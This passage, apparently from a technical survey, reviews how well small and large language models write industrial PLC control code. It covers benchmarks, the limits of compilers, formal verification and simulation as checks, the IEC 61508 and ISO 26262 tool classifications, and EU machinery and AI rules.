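With retrieval and repairs, the fine-tuned local model tied with GPT-5 and beat GPT-4.1, which had written its exercises. On its first attempt, the local model trailed GPT-5 by 14 points, about twice the standard error, so the compiler's feedback accounts for part of the tie. Fine-tuning helped the local model far more than retrieval did.

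The models tied only on whether their programs compiled. When the team read the programs, they found that the local model often produced incoherent logic, misused functions and left useless empty arrays in the code. Users preferred GPT-4.1, whose programs were better structured and came with explanations. The local model had stopped giving explanations after fine-tuning. The test also wasn't fully local, because retrieval used an embedding model from OpenAI. A plant without a network connection would need to replace that model.

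Haag, Fuchs and colleagues at Siemens had already used the compiler during training in *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024). They first trained Phi-3 14B, a dense model from the same year, on about 1,300 examples. In each of nine further rounds, the model wrote 15 programs per task. The compiler rejected some, and GPT-3.5 judged the rest. Training then made the accepted programs more likely than the rejected ones.

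The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% to about 70%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5 (2023). Only about 39% both compiled and were judged correct by GPT-4. Nobody ran the programs, and GPT-4 was instructed to tolerate minor mistakes, so the true share of correct programs could be lower.

### Invented instructions

Instruction List is an older language in which each line holds one instruction. For example, `LD X1` followed by `OUT Y0` switches output Y0 on whenever input X1 is on. The standard no longer includes it, but many older Mitsubishi controllers still run it. *Multi-Hardware Benchmarking of Open-Source Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that models often write instructions that do not exist. It tested ten open models on 285 questions, with and without three similar solved examples in the prompt.

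No open compiler exists for this dialect, so the researchers wrote a static checker, a program that examines code without running it. These are the results for five of the models. "Known" is the average share of lines that began with an instruction the checker recognized:

| Model | Passed alone | Passed with examples | Known alone | Known with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (2024) | 24.2% | 85.3% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
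| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) | 34.7% | 82.1% | 74.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 8.1% | 14.7% | 89.1% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 18.3% | 43.9% | 60.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B (2026) | 70.9% | 95.8% | 93.7% | 100% |

The examples reduced unrecognized instructions for most models, and a 7B model with examples passed more often than a 122B model without them. But the examples came from the same 285 items used for testing. Each item's own answer was excluded from retrieval, but near-copies could still be retrieved. The 7B model gained 86.7 points on sixty traffic-light items that differed only in their timer settings, compared with 30 points on the ten questions about timers and counters. The result applies much more to a maintenance engineer who has many similar programs on file than to someone who needs a new kind of program.

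The checker also distorted some scores. Llama 3.3 70B tended to begin its answers with phrases such as "To design the traffic light control logic", and the checker parsed "To" as the instruction TO, which needs four operands. This error accounts for 214 of the model's 243 failures. Qwen3.5 122B passed more often than the human reference answers (93.3%) only because 19 of those reference answers were explanations without code.

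PLC instructions invented by a language model are less dangerous than invented software packages because the controller's instruction set is fixed. An attacker cannot add to it, and the compiler rejects any instruction outside it. Invented instructions therefore lead to delays and retries, but a real instruction applied to the wrong input compiles without an error.

### Correct behavior in simulation

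For CycleBench, Chen, Hu and colleagues collected 301 Structured Text tasks with hidden reference programs. They ran each generated program next to the reference and compared every output after every scan. The study includes Qwen3.6-27B on a local machine and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026:

| | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One program: compiled | 80.1% | 96.7% |
| One program: correct in every scan | 69.8% | 84.4% |
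| Five candidates with repair and self-tests: correct | 82.7% | 86.7% |

In the third row, the model wrote its own tests, then five programs. It got one chance to repair each program that didn't compile, and the software picked the program that did best on the tests. This procedure cut the 27B model's deficit from 15 points to 4, and a 4-point gap on 301 tasks could be due to chance. It also brought the small model almost level with a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The 27B model ran with reasoning switched off, so the first comparison may understate its ability.

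To gain the extra accuracy, the method used an average of 18,197 tokens per task across the study's eight models, compared with 1,929 for a single program. Chen and colleagues developed the method on the same 301 tasks, so it may do less well on others.

Most of the tasks are small, and the median reference program has 29 lines. Across the eight models, single attempts were correct 87% of the time when the reference had at most 20 lines, and 49% when it had more than 80.

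PLCWorld simulates the equipment, which a comparison with a reference program's outputs leaves out. The program's commands move simulated devices and workpieces, whose positions determine the next sensor readings. Kim and colleagues tested no model known to be smaller than 40B parameters, so their results are a reference point for larger general models. GPT-5.5 completed 84.0% of easy cases and 84.1% of medium ones, but only 24.5% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment.

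Safety violations were counted separately because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule along the way. On hard motion tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a rule in 65% of the cases that ran. Of all cases whose programs had passed an initial check of format and connections, 37% ended in failure or a violation. A 27B model from early 2026 is unlikely to do well on coordinated equipment, since the leading models of that period did this badly, though nobody has tested this.

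### Code on real equipment

There is very little evidence from physical machines. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, connected a later version of the Mitsubishi assistant to a plant that sorts metal discs by color. An engineer asked for a sequence of discs, started the compiler, and confirmed the transfer to the controller. The plant then carried out the new sequence. The paper describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

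The team also had to explain the layout to the model, because the list of inputs and outputs did not show where the disc magazines stood or in what order the discs passed the actuators. Kersting and Benndorf also cite an earlier system, LLM4PLC, which used feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and formal verification to raise success on a manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72%.

### What each check misses

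A compiler finds syntax errors, wrong types and unknown names. Across all eight models and four ways of generating code in CycleBench, 84.0% of programs compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly, so about one in seven compiled programs behaved incorrectly.

Static analysis can find a missing end instruction or an output that two lines both set, but it can't detect that a programmer wrote the stop button's address instead of the start button's, since both are valid. Tu and colleagues scored programs by whether their text contained the expected calls and constants. Three earlier systems scored 72 to 76 out of 100 on this measure, but 22 to 31 in tests that ran the programs. The system with the highest text score had the lowest score in those tests.

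Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the program satisfies a stated property for every possible input. This gives stronger assurance than any test, but only for the stated property and only if the tool can handle the code. In one set of programs that Tu and colleagues checked, 32 contained a common type of timer, and the tool reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties for those 32 programs. The properties can also be wrong. PLC engineers found defects in the checks for 43 of 117 benchmark tasks.

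A model can also make the same mistake in both the program and the properties used to check it. In one PLCWorld task, a model wrote code that would release a workpiece only after the receiver confirmed having it. The receiver could confirm only after the release, so the machine waited forever. The model had written the same mistaken order into the properties, so the program passed.

Simulation finds faults of this kind, but only in the situations it covers and at the moments when outputs are checked. When Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of 157 faulty programs at only every fifth scan, they missed 34 of the faults. They missed 98 when they compared only the final scan. One of their reference programs could loop forever on certain inputs, but none of the scenarios used to score that task included those inputs. PLCWorld models response times but not contact forces or bending parts,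 and its makers have not compared it with measurements from real equipment.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real controller to a simulated plant. It can reveal a program that takes too long to finish within its scan cycle, which tests in simulated time miss, but it still depends on the plant model. Tests on the machine itself don't need a plant model, but they are slow, and engineers can't safely provoke every fault, so rare combinations go untested. Mező and Jacsó warn of generated programs whose emergency behavior doesn't work, a fault that normal operation would not reveal.

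Human reviewers can notice that the specification is wrong, which no automatic check does. They are less reliable at following values through many scans. In CycleBench, two people who classified 40 faulty programs disagreed about the main fault in seven of them, even though they knew the programs were wrong. Review also depends on readable code, and users in the Mitsubishi trial said readability was a weakness of the small model.

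Combining checks can help, but it uses more tokens. Tu and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 65 tasks in existing projects, adding first a review of the specification, then compilation, then tests on a running controller program. Average agreement with the reference outputs rose from 23 out of 100 without these checks to 30, 44 and 54 as each was added, while the tokens used per task rose from 34,000 to 129,000. Kim and colleagues later tested adapted versions of this system and three others with GPT-5.5 and found no consistent improvement over asking the model directly.

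### How safety standards treat the tools

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a press when someone opens its guard. It does not govern a program that merely sorts discs. The 2010 edition divides offline tools into three classes by the harm their faults can do:

| Class | Effect of a fault in the tool | Language model used to |
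|---|---|---|
| T1 | cannot affect the executable code | explain a manual |
| T2 | can leave an existing error undetected | write tests |
| T3 | can put an error into the code | write control code |

For a T3 tool, the developer needs either evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or effective measures against the faults it may introduce. Only the second option is realistic for a language model, because no specification defines the right output for every request. In practice, the developer treats the generated code as the work of an untrusted programmer and verifies it as fully as the safety function requires. The classification does not depend on parameter count. But each new version of a tool needs its own qualification, which favors local models, because a local model's file stays the same until its owner replaces it, while a cloud provider can change a model without changing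 its name.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, rates a software tool together with the checks that follow it. Under the 2018 edition, the developer first determines whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or let one go undetected. If so, the developer estimates how likely the later steps are to prevent or catch such an error. High confidence in those steps gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification of the tool. Medium confidence gives level 2 and anything lower gives level 3, and both require qualification, for example by validating the tool. A model that writes brake software could reach level 1 if the later checks are good enough. The evidence on compilers and sampled tests suggests that those checks would have to include much more than a successful build.

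Both schemes suit a model on an engineer's PC, where code is checked before it reaches the machine, but they fit poorly when an edge device writes new code during operation. IEC 61508 treats a tool that can influence a running safety system as part of that system, so the model itself would have to meet the requirements for safety software. The standard also advises against dynamic reconfiguration at the upper three of its four safety levels. A model that issues commands directly is part of the control system rather than a tool. In both cases, the usual solution is a separate, conventionally built safety controller that can stop the machine whatever the model does.

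### European Union rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to machines and safety components placed on the EU market, including safety software sold separately. The manufacturer is responsible for the finished control program, whether a person or a model wrote it. The regulation also requires that a record of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine is on the market be kept for five years. A device that rewrote its own safety code would add to that record with every change.

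An outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a model whose parameters stay fixed after installation.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, and that product needs an outside assessment. A model that only helps an engineer write code would probably not qualify, while one that directly controls a safety function could. Under the original text, the duties for these high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products, so manufacturers should check whether the 2027 date still applies.

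### Energy in the control trials

None of these trials reports an energy measurement. The Instruction List study calls Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with examples its most energy-efficient set-up, but it recorded only time. The examples shortened the model's answers and cut the average time from 9.6 to 6.7 seconds on the same machine. The time per program that passed the checker fell from about 40 to 8 seconds, and at a steady power draw the energy would fall by the same proportion.

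For the 27B model in CycleBench, the earlier estimate of 7 J per written token gives a rough upper limit, because some of the tokens belong to prompts, which need less energy. A single program would take up to 4 watt-hours, and the version with five candidates up to 35. An engineer's PC can easily supply that, but a battery-powered robot with 50 watt-hours could not spare that much for one routine.
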